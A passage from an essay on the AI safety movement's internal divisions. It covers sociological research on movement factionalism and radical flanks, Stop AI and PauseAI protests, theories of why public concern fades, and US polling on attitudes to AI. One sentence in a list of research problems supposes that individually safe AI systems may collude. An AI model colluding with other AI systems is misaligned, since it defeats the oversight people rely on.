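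The two camps also overlap to some extent. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers used terms from both fields, though a single matching keyword was enough to count. Co-authorship data also don't capture links between people who read and cite each other's work.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how 1,775 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers treated the other field. They used a language model to score each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 tried to bridge them, and 32 rejected the other field's approach outright. Outright rejection was more than four times as likely in ethics papers as in safety papers.

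Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores don't measure intent. A paper on facial recognition may have no reason to discuss rogue AI. The scoring was also difficult. The researchers' ratings agreed only moderately with the model's at first. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgments.

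### Problems for joint research

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not try to merge the two communities or reconcile their philosophies. They propose that researchers work together on specific problems:

1. **What tests prove.** Both fields doubt that benchmarks measure what their designers claim, so they could develop shared standards of evidence.
2. **Safeguards that conflict.** Methods that reduce toxic language can make a model biased against marginalised groups, and it is harder to make a model both private and robust than to do either alone. Researchers could study which safeguards clash and who suffers as a result.
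3. **Open models.** A developer that releases a model for anyone to download and modify makes misuse easier but also spreads power more widely.
4. **Many AI systems together.** Systems that are safe individually may collude or fail in the same way. Only six of the 163 papers dealt with this.
5. **Races between developers.** The papers that discuss competition mostly agree that it undermines safety, but disagree about whether anyone could enforce cooperation.

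The work on tests looks the most promising, because it doesn't require agreement about which harms matter most and it fits Arnold and Toner's call for better measurement. *Mind the Gap!* suggests a benchmark that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. But so far the two fields overlap most directly on the question of whose values AI should follow, and none of the 59 bridging papers addressed technical robustness.

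Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding out of their analysis, although they say it may be a primary cause of hostility between the fields. They also set aside cases where the two sides' goals might be incompatible. Open models could be one such case. Keeping a powerful model private makes it harder for criminals to misuse but leaves control with a few companies, which is the AI populists' main complaint.

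## Whether division weakens a movement

The quarrels over protest, Anthropic and present harms would matter little if divided movements did as well as united ones. Sociologists have studied whether they do for half a century, and their answers depend on what they mean by division. It can mean that a movement contains many organisations doing different work, that its members have conflicting goals, or that they fight openly until an organisation splits or expels members.

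The AI safety movement is divided in three ways. Its groups do different work, with METR testing models while PauseAI marches. Its advocates also disagree, since some want Anthropic in the lead and others want it to stop. Some groups have internal splits as well, and the protest group Stop AI expelled one of its founders in late 2025. In *Infighting and Insurrection*, Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) complain that researchers often treat every kind of conflict as the same problem. Activists can argue for years without splitting up, and arguing sometimes helps them work out what they have in common.

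### Many organisations

People tend to assume that a movement works best with a single chain of command, which Gerlach (1971) called a "powerful bias". The movements he described kept dividing into segments, and even their own members thought they were disorganised.

The American civil rights movement is a good counterexample to the claim that division weakens a movement. The NAACP fought in the courts, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) recruited young people willing to risk sit-ins, and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) ran the Freedom Rides against segregated buses. According to the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, probably none of these groups could have achieved alone what the whole movement did. That is plausible, but movements with many organisations have also failed, so variety is not enough.

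Even a formal split can leave a movement with more organizations for people to join. The National Organization for Women split twice in its early years. Conservative members from Ohio walked out over its support for abortion rights, and many trade unionists left because it backed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have ended special legal protections for working women. One participant wondered whether anyone would be left. But the Ohio group founded the Women's Equity Action League, which women who disliked the abortion campaign could join instead.

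This kind of division looks fairly harmless for AI safety. Even Leicht wants many small groups. The main drawback is competition for money, members and press attention, which can push groups towards more extreme positions as each looks for a niche. Competition for money may be especially intense in AI safety because many of its organisations depend on the same few funders.

### Conflicting goals

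Conflicting goals can do more damage, as they did in the American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Moderates lobbied politely for gradual cuts in weapons spending, while radicals wanted to change the whole conduct of war. Some radicals broke into secure sites, hammered on weapons and poured their own blood over them. Kretschmer writes in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* that progress stalled and distrust grew as the two factions fought for control.

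Yet the wider anti-nuclear movement also succeeded while divided. Activists formed a coalition to organise demonstrations around a United Nations meeting on the arms race, then quarrelled over whether to demand only a nuclear freeze or to address other injustices too, but the demonstrations were still enormous. The freeze campaign never stopped the arms race, but *The Outcomes of Social Movements* credits it with pushing President Reagan into arms control talks. By the four tests of influence, it set the agenda without getting the policy it wanted.

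Kretschmer advises coalitions to stick to what their members agree on and leave the rest to separate groups. The opponents of a federal moratorium on state AI laws could do this easily, since they only had to oppose one proposal. The dispute over Anthropic is harder to set aside. If one adviser tells a senator to stop all frontier training and another says to keep the most careful company in front, the senator can't follow both and may well ignore them.

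### Gamson's 53 protest groups

The best-known evidence against open conflict comes from the sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson took a random sample of 53 American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945, and judged each by two results. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman. It won new advantages if the people it spoke for gained something it had sought. For AI safety advocates, acceptance would roughly mean being consulted, and new advantages would be more like getting a law passed.

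*The Outcomes of Social Movements* reports that 58% of the groups won their opponents' acceptance, new advantages, or both. Fuller puts the share that won new advantages at 49%, which implies that about 9% won only acceptance. Gamson called that outcome co-optation, and it is close to what critics of expert advocacy fear.

Some members broke away in a formal schism in 43% of the groups, and those groups were less likely to succeed. Gamson concluded that "the sorry reputation of factionalism is a deserved one." He also found that centralised groups split less often and that groups with a single demand did better than those with several.

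Gamson published his full dataset, so other researchers could check his conclusions. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, a review that shares its title with the textbook chapter, describes four reanalyses:

- Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, used statistical methods that could weigh several causes at once. The best predictor of success was not trying to replace or destroy an opponent, followed by having many alliances and then by avoiding factional splits.
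- Mirowsky and Ross (1981) found that a group's own beliefs, goals and organisation mattered more than outside support or circumstances. They also confirmed that groups that split did worse.
- Frey and colleagues (1992) again found that groups did better if they avoided splits and did not try to displace their opponents.
- Goldstone (1980) found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success. What mattered was whether the whole country was in crisis.

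Three of the four support Gamson on splits, but they all rely on the same 53 groups, so they share many of the same weaknesses. Trade unions made up much of the sample, and one group's success may have depended on another's. It is also hard to tell whether splits caused failure. A group that is already losing has more to argue about, and a group that has just won may break up because its members disagree about what to do next.

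The result is also hard to apply to AI because Gamson compared organisations. His study suggests that a split inside PauseAI would be bad for PauseAI, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the movement suffers from containing both PauseAI and METR. If anything, Steedly and Foley's finding on alliances suggests that separate organisations can do well if they support one another.

The result about displacing opponents may matter more. A group that wants to end OpenAI's main line of research threatens the company's existence, while one that asks it to publish safety tests does not. Goldstone's result also fits recent events quite well. If Leicht is right that the US government acted in 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the banks, greater unity among advocates would probably not have made the government act much sooner.

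### How radicals might help moderates

Some sociologists think a movement can benefit from one kind of division, in which a radical flank uses more extreme tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. The flank may make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it may damage the whole movement's reputation. Herbert Haines called the resulting change in support for moderates, whether up or down, the radical flank effect.

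Haines used funding to test whether black radicals had provoked a white backlash against moderate civil rights groups. He collected figures for 1952 to 1970 on the income that seven organisations, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical SNCC, received from outside sources such as individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. If radicals had hurt the moderates, donors should have given the moderates less.

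Morgan (1990) reports in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book, that the outside income of moderate civil rights groups generally rose from 1957, while that of SNCC and CORE generally fell after 1965. The NAACP is the clearest case. In the 1950s, white authorities in the Deep South considered it too radical to tolerate, but it looked moderate once newer groups began holding sit-ins, and contributions to it increased tenfold over the next several years.

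However, 46% of the outside income in Haines's data is estimated or missing. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the gaps are worse for the radical groups than for the moderates, whose income he was trying to explain. A more serious problem is that funding for the whole movement rose dramatically in the 1960s, so moderates might have gained from the extra attention even if every group had behaved like the NAACP.

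The parallel with AI safety is also weak on funding. The moderate groups Haines studied gained from white donors who had given little before, but many moderate AI safety organisations already have committed funding from Coefficient Giving.

Radicals might still help moderates bargain with politicians. Haines pointed out that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act during a racial crisis, and that both met demands moderates had made for years. Kretschmer describes a more deliberate example from Texas, where self-described moderates wanted to add women's equality to the state constitution. They presented radical feminists as an enemy they shared with conservative lawmakers, and won over legislators who had resisted the bill. The researchers who studied that campaign recommend the tactic only where politicians are otherwise closed to a movement. AI safety advocates who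 can already get meetings have less reason to try it.

Historical cases can't easily show whether radicals help a movement succeed, since radicals may turn to extreme tactics because moderates are already winning. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns and found no general pattern in how armed groups on the same side affected their results.

### Two experiments on radical tactics

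Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tried to settle the question of cause with two online experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. The first, on animal rights, had 1,116 American participants, and the second, on the climate, had 1,656.

Every participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and demands separately, creating four versions. In the animal rights experiment, the first group's members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked offices, covered delivery trucks in blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence. They demanded either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics included damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars.

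Participants rated the first group and then read about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same. The table shows how they rated the moderate group.

| Rating of the moderate group | First group used radical tactics | First group used moderate tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.25 | 5.01 |
| Identification, animal rights (7-point scale) | 4.44 | 4.09 |
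| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 73.2 | 69.3 |
| Identification, climate (100-point scale) | 59.0 | 53.8 |
| Willingness to act for the group, climate (100-point scale) | 53.1 | 48.9 |

All five differences were statistically significant but small, and none depended on whether participants were Republicans or Democrats. In both experiments, the gain in support was about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Radical tactics greatly reduced support for the group that used them, from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal rights experiment, but did not reduce support for the broader cause.

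Radical demands did not raise support for the moderate group in either experiment. They made people identify with it a little more in the first experiment but not in the second. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements, which any group can word carefully.

The experiments suggest that calls to ban superintelligence will do little on their own to raise public support for groups that want audits, though some advocates hope such calls will make audits look moderate. The calls may still have that effect on legislators, who compare bills and look for a compromise, but neither experiment tested this.

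Radical tactics may also help moderates less when combined with radical demands. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 4.90 to 5.32 when the first group's demands were moderate, but only from 5.12 to 5.17 when they were radical. The difference between those gains could easily be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant and was much smaller in the climate experiment.

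The experiments probably make the effect look more positive than it usually is. Participants met the moderate group soon after the radical one, so the contrast was fresh. In ordinary life, weeks might pass between a news story about a blockade and one about a policy group, and people might remember only that some activists had behaved badly. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this. They also compared moderate groups that had a radical neighbour with those that had a moderate one, but did not test a movement with only the moderate group.

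### Blockades in Britain and Germany

Social Change Lab looked for the same effect outside an experiment. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. The pollster YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample just before the campaign and again afterwards, and 1,415 people answered both times. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most tended to show larger gains in support for Friends of the Earth.

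The UN climate summit COP27 took place around the same time and could have helped every climate group. Social Change Lab replies that if the summit explained everything, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should have been associated with more support for climate policies as well as for Friends of the Earth, but it was associated only with the latter. That is a reasonable answer, though people who follow the news closely might have learned more about both groups. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have made the contrast between them stronger, as in the experiments.

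The result is mixed for campaigners. Support for climate policies also rose between the two surveys, but it rose no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others, and Social Change Lab attributes most of the rise to coverage of the summit. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with people who already disliked the moderate group becoming slightly less favourable to climate policies as they heard more about Just Stop Oil.

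A German experiment found no benefit to moderates from disruptive protest. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave 1,698 people one of three invented news reports about a climate protest in Berlin. In one, the protesters stayed in a park. In another, they blocked the street beside it, and in the third, they blocked the street and an angry driver used force against them. Support for the protesters' actions averaged 8.0 on an 11-point scale for the protest in the park, but 5.9 and 5.6 for the two blockades. Which report people read made little difference to their support for the protesters' demands or their feelings towards other climate activists, including the more moderate Fridays for Future.

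The difference from the American experiments may have several explanations. Each German participant read about only one protest, so nobody had just compared a radical group with a moderate one. Blocking a street is also much milder than throwing stones. Joly and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and an email list. Germans had also already seen so much coverage of road blockades that one more story may have changed few minds.

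Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two further experiments, one with 178 Australian students and one with 511 people in Britain. Protesters who blockaded and spray-painted a building received less support than those who held a peaceful rally. In the British experiment, however, the extreme protest made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act. Whether the target was a fossil fuel company or a shop made little difference.

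The most consistent finding is that disruptive protesters make themselves unpopular. They have either no effect on moderates or a small positive one, and these studies found no clear loss of support for the cause. But nearly all the studies concern climate change, which most people had formed a view on long before the protests. Jarren Nylund, who worked on the Australian and British experiments, suggests that this makes support for climate action more resilient. AI safety has had much less time to develop that resilience.

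### Stop AI and the use of disruption

Stop AI formed in 2024 in Oakland, California, and wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most mental tasks. PauseAI keeps its protests legal, but Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. These tactics won attention. In November 2025, during a trial of Stop AI members, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office had a subpoena delivered to Sam Altman while he was on stage at a public event.

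Soon afterwards, members fell out over the organisation, and one of its leaders said that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, had punched him. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared days later. Its members feared that he might attack OpenAI, so they warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack took place. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

Older research may help explain such a bitter dispute. Ghaziani and Kretschmer describe a long-standing finding that organisations which demand intense commitment and strict agreement produce more factions than those with looser membership. Blocking doors and risking prosecution takes commitment, whereas PauseAI US welcomes anyone who supports its solution. But this was one man's expulsion from a small group, and there is little sign that it harmed the rest of the movement.

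More serious violence followed in April 2026, with the Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home. The evidence on whether violence helps a cause is mixed. Gamson found that groups which used it succeeded more often, but Steedly and Foley found that it added little to their predictions. Giugni cites studies in which violence hurt strikers in the United States and Italy, and others in which it seemed to help them in France. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* notes that even in Gamson's data, nonviolent disruption was more closely linked to success than violence was.

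Disruption works best for people whose cooperation an institution needs. The sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that poor people's movements won concessions by withholding work, rent or obedience. Stop AI has little of that power, because blocking a doorway doesn't interrupt a training run in a distant data centre. AI researchers have far more, since a company would struggle to replace many of them at once. A strike inside a frontier company would be much more like the protests Piven and Cloward studied.

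A study of 212 American protests from 1960 to 1971 found that disruption worked less well when outsiders already supported the protesters or might come to support them. If Leicht is right that AI safety has real but quiet public support, blockades put that support at risk.

### Whether the public can tell the groups apart

Moderates can gain from a contrast with radicals only if people know that the two are different. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements, where the distinction is clearer. About 87% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil before it blocked the M25, and Friends of the Earth has been campaigning for decades. AI protests that draw two dozen people can't have made Stop AI or PauseAI nearly as familiar. Their names are also easy to confuse with each other and with a separate campaign called "Stop the AI Race".

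Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to moderates to shrink, and perhaps become a loss, if opponents convince the public that the two groups are really one. This gives opponents a strong reason to encourage the confusion, and Leicht fears such guilt by association. Opponents can easily point to the man arrested over the attack on Altman's home, who had posted in PauseAI's chat group.

Simpson and colleagues think moderates would strengthen the contrast with radicals by criticising them openly. PauseAI's condemnation of the attack and Stop AI's warning to the police may both have had this effect. Criticising radicals' tactics is probably safer than criticising their goals, because a policy group can reject blockades without weakening the case for regulation, but it undermines its own argument if it calls fear of extinction absurd.

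No one appears to have published an experiment on AI protest. The multi-country study of political messages about AI did not test how people react to protesters. In a useful experiment, researchers would show one group a report of a Stop AI blockade, a second group a report of a legal PauseAI march, and a third group nothing about protest. A week or two later, they would ask all three groups about a research group such as METR and about particular safety laws. The delay would show whether any contrast lasts, and the third group would provide a baseline without protest.

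## Why concern about a distant danger might fade

Even a united movement could lose the public if people worried less about AI as it became more useful to them. Researchers have several explanations for why concern about a danger fades or never forms. Most come from studies of pollution, nuclear power or climate change, so they may not fit AI. They also predict different things, so a poll result that supports one can count against another.

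### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans rarely pay close attention to any domestic problem for long, even when it remains unsolved. He described five stages:

1. The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
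3. People realise that a solution would be expensive, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Cars cause smog, for example, but they also get people to work.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By then a newer problem is usually attracting attention.
5. The problem returns to the news only occasionally, but the agencies and programmes that governments created at the peak usually survive.

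Benefits matter most in the third stage. A pause in AI development seems like a bigger sacrifice once people consider which medicines or tools they might have to wait for.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these usually have three features: most people don't suffer much from the problem, the arrangements behind it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting, or no longer is. AI clearly has the second feature. The first is harder to apply, because an AI catastrophe could hurt everybody but hasn't happened yet. AI mostly lacks the third, since new models and accidents keep it in the news.

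Downs relied on his own impressions rather than data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare both sides of a peak, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, so government attention fell but not to its old level. Public concern seemed to matter too, since activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, and in the following decade in four others.

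This evidence is useful but indirect. A government can reorganise an agency while the public pays no attention, and figures for whole decades can't show a surge that lasts a few months. Peters and Hogwood also exempt some crises from the cycle, such as the Second World War, because they would have continued even if the public had lost interest.

Public concern about the environment, Downs's main example, lasted longer than a simple reading of his theory suggests. Downs had expected it to outlast most other issues, according to *All the Leaves Are Brown* in the Claremont Review of Books. *Environment an enduring concern*, published in Resources, draws on a review of a decade of polls. It reports that pollution largely disappeared from people's answers when pollsters asked them to name the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection lasted.

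For AI, the theory predicts that a surge of attention like the one in September 2026 will fade as people learn what they would give up in a slowdown. The fall should be largest in polls that ask people to name the country's most important problem, and much smaller in polls that ask whether AI is dangerous or needs regulation. Attention should also stay above its pre-surge level. But Downs let the length of each stage vary, so if concern keeps rising, a supporter of the theory can always say the decline hasn't started yet.

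### Why useful technologies seem safer

*A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people who judged a technology high in risk tended to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. The pattern was linked to people's overall opinion of the technology. If they liked it, they thought it was both safer and more useful. Among actual technologies, however, high risk and high benefit should often go together, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless.

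One explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge the risks and benefits of something by their general feeling about it instead of weighing each separately. If people judge AI this way, a chatbot that helps someone write a job application could make AI seem safer to them, although that help is not evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested this explanation. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities, from cars to chemical plants. About half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which should have made them reason less and rely more on feeling. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure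 and −0.33 without it (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The difference was in the expected direction but only borderline significant.

In the second experiment, 213 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated all three again. A text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered the average risk rating for nuclear power from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, even though it didn't mention any benefits.

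Despite these averages, the texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the trials, and the other rating moved as predicted in 34%.

The basic result has mostly held up. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how each kind of text changed people's rating of the quality it did not discuss.

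| What the text said | Rating of the other quality | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

Three of the four results fit the theory. The exception is that people who read about low benefits did not think the risks were any higher. The first row matters most for AI because it suggests that good news about what AI can do will make people less afraid of it. But reading about high risks had a larger effect on perceived benefits, so a serious accident could make AI seem less useful as well as more dangerous.

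Neither version of the experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. As Efendic and colleagues point out, some people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. Participants also gave their second ratings straight after reading the texts, so the experiments don't show whether the change would last.

Two German surveys apply the same approach to AI. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate short statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Perceived benefits predicted people's overall judgement of a statement more strongly than perceived risks did (coefficients of 0.71 and −0.50). Together they explained 96.4% of the variation, which is so high that many participants may have given much the same answer to the questions about benefit, risk and overall judgement.

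The second survey, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. Familiarity with AI may make people like it, though people who already like AI are also more likely to study it. People can also view AI favourably and still fear catastrophe. In the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, many put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

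If the link between risk and benefit holds for AI, people should rate its risks lower once they start using it and find it useful. Pollsters can't test this by comparing users with non-users, because people who already fear AI may avoid it. They would need to question the same people before and after they start using it. The link should also be strongest in questions about AI in general. Someone might use a chatbot and still want governments to ban superintelligence, and if many people think that way, perceived benefits and fear of catastrophe could rise together.

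### Whether danger feels far away

A danger can seem distant because it is in the future, in another place, unlikely, or a threat to other people. Psychologists call this psychological distance. According to construal-level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed, people think about distant things more abstractly. For example, someone might think of moving house as a fresh start when the move is a year away, but as packing boxes when it is tomorrow.

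Many climate campaigners concluded that people do too little about climate change because it feels remote. The evidence for this is weak, as is the evidence for the broader theory that people worry less about distant dangers. The theory seems to fit human extinction caused by AI even better, since extinction would be unprecedented and many people would expect it to be decades away, if it happens at all.

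*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Distance in time made people think more abstractly by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. The effect of distance in space was 0.04, compared with 0.55 originally, and could easily have been due to chance. Making an event less likely had no clear effect either. Distance between people seemed to make them think less abstractly, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but this effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options.

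*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply defending the theory, attributes the multi-country study's results to inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing or weak ways of suggesting distance. It also reports a new study that did find an effect of distance in time. Some of these criticisms may be fair, but even if the theory is right, thinking about a danger abstractly is not the same as caring less about it.

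*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023), a review of the evidence, found that most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby. People who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and attempts to make it feel closer did not reliably make people do more.

UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), an article by the psychologist Ben Newell, describes the review, which covered 27 opinion polls. As early as 1997, almost half of Americans in one poll thought climate change had already begun. The review also examined 30 studies of attempts to change how distant the problem seemed. For example, people who watched videos about local effects were no more likely to intend to help the environment than those who watched videos about effects far away. In some research,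 people who thought climate change would affect distant places were more willing to support action.

The finding that climate change already feels close may not carry over to AI, because people can see floods and bushfires but have never seen a superintelligence. The other finding is more likely to apply, that making a danger feel closer doesn't reliably lead to action. Newell thinks campaigners would do better to convince people that they can act and that their actions will work. This will be difficult for AI safety advocates, since the most an ordinary person can usually do is write to a politician or join a small protest.

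If people worry less about dangers that seem distant, the spread of AI should increase concern rather than reduce it. People who see AI doing their colleagues' work will find it easier to imagine more powerful systems, and may expect them sooner. Polls could test this by asking when people expect AI to exceed human abilities. Among people who think catastrophe is equally likely, those who expect this sooner should worry more. But if the climate results are a good guide, the extra worry may lead to little extra action.

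### The finite pool of worry

Another possibility is that people can only worry about so much at once. If so, a war or a recession would make them worry less about AI, even if nothing about AI had changed. The psychologist Elke Weber applied this idea to climate change in 2006. *Credible Threat*, a study of attitudes to climate change and COVID-19, also calls it a "worry budget".

The pandemic was a good test of whether a new worry reduces concern about an older one. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and people considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. But with 14 months between the surveys, they could have missed a brief fall during the first weeks of lockdown.

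Other studies support the idea. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites some evidence that during the pandemic people worried less about climate change, discussed it less online and paid less attention to news about it. It also cites research in which such worry fell during armed conflicts, but describes the evidence as mixed overall.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating attention and worry as the same thing. Attention is limited, since a newspaper has only one front page and a person can read only so many articles in a day. But people who stop reading about climate change because of a pandemic may still be just as worried about it. The idea of a finite pool is therefore more convincing for attention than for worry.

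A real fall in worry could affect policy, though. *Credible Threat* found that people who saw climate change or the coronavirus as a greater threat were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce it.

The finite pool of worry hypothesis predicts that fear of an AI catastrophe will fall when another crisis dominates the news. It doesn't predict that people will stop fearing AI because they find it useful, since the hypothesis is about competing worries. Worries about AI's present harms could also compete with fear of a catastrophe. As AI spreads, people who fear for their jobs might worry less about extinction. This is close to the distraction hypothesis, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not support.

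Pollsters can test the prediction only if they ask about each worry separately. If people must rank their concerns, one has to fall whenever another rises, so the pool will look finite even if it isn't. If separate ratings of worry about job losses and extinction rise together as AI spreads, that would be evidence against a finite pool.

### Discounting the future

People usually prefer a reward now to the same reward later, and they may treat harms in a similar way. After experiments in which pigeons chose between food rewards with different delays, the psychologist James Mazur proposed a simple formula in 1987:

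V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the outcome, D is the delay before it happens, and k measures how steeply someone discounts the future. V is how much the outcome weighs in a decision today.

Suppose someone expects AI to cause a harm of size 100 in 20 years, and that k is 0.25 a year. The harm weighs 100/(1 + 0.25 × 20), or 16.7, so a benefit of 20 from AI today outweighs it. If the same person comes to believe that the harm is only 2 years away, it weighs 100/(1 + 0.25 × 2), or 66.7, and outweighs the benefit. The two weigh the same when the harm is 16 years away.

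The numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out probability. If the person thinks the harm has a 10% chance of happening, its expected size is only 10, so the benefit outweighs it even if the harm is due tomorrow. At a delay of 2 years, the chance would have to be above 30% for the harm to outweigh the benefit. But 100 may be much too small a number for the end of humanity. A harm of 1,000 would still have a weight of 166.7 at a delay of 20 years.

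The formula can therefore support almost any conclusion, depending on the numbers used. Mazur also designed it for rewards, and people may not think of their own extinction as a large negative reward. Some might refuse to accept any risk of extinction in exchange for a better chatbot, while others might not believe in the risk enough to give it any weight.

The shape of the curve is more informative than the particular numbers. The first year of delay reduces the weight of the harm from 100 to 80, while the twentieth reduces it only from 17.4 to 16.7. If discounting explains opinion about AI, people who expect a catastrophe within a few years should support costly safety measures much more than people who expect one in 10 years, but support should differ little between those who expect it in 20 years and those who expect it in 30.

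If people discount distant harms, their concern could either rise or fall as AI spreads. Faster progress may make the harm seem closer, but the benefits grow too. If the benefit in the example rose from 20 to 70, it would outweigh even a harm that was 2 years away. People could then become more convinced of the danger and still oppose a pause.

### Organised beneficiaries

Politicians may neglect a distant danger even if the public keeps worrying about it. AI companies, their investors and businesses that rely on their products know what they would lose from a slowdown, and they can fund lobbyists and super PACs such as Leading the Future to prevent it. The economist Mancur Olson's classic explanation, from 1965, is that a small group whose members each have a lot to gain can organise more easily than a large group whose members each have little to gain.

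An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so people have plenty to gain from preventing it. But one person's letter or donation hardly changes the risk, and a safety law would benefit everyone, whether or not they campaigned for it. Many people will therefore leave the work to others.

People saved by a successful law will also never know it. If audits prevent a disaster in 2030, nobody can identify who would have died, but a company can easily show what the audits cost. Politicians who voted for the audits will find it hard to claim credit. Leicht's point that a fall in the risk would be invisible applies to politicians seeking votes as much as to activists.

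Downs took an example of organised beneficiaries from American transport policy. Cities badly needed better public transport for the poor, but car owners and the powerful car and highway lobbies benefited from a ban on using fuel taxes to pay for it. Unlike people saved from a future disaster, though, the passengers already existed and could see what they lacked.

The imbalance is only partial, because AI also has organised opponents. People who live near data centres can see the drawbacks for themselves, and they have blocked many projects. Government agencies can also help keep an issue on the political agenda. Peters and Hogwood note that once a government creates an agency for a problem, the agency's staff and the people it serves have reasons to defend it. The UK AI Security Institute could give AI safety that kind of permanent support.

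If organised interests are the main obstacle, polls should keep showing strong support for regulation while legislators weaken or delay it. This gap between public opinion and legislation should grow as more businesses depend on AI. People whose income depends on the industry should also oppose strict rules more than others who find AI just as useful. If support for regulation falls among ordinary users, lobbying alone is a poor explanation, and the link between perceived risk and benefit becomes a more likely one.

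## What polls show about concern and benefits, 2021 to 2026

American polls since 2021 mostly don't show people worrying less about AI as they find it more useful. In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%.

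### One question, six times

| Year | All adults: more excited | All adults: more concerned | Under 30: more concerned | Aged 50 to 64: more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
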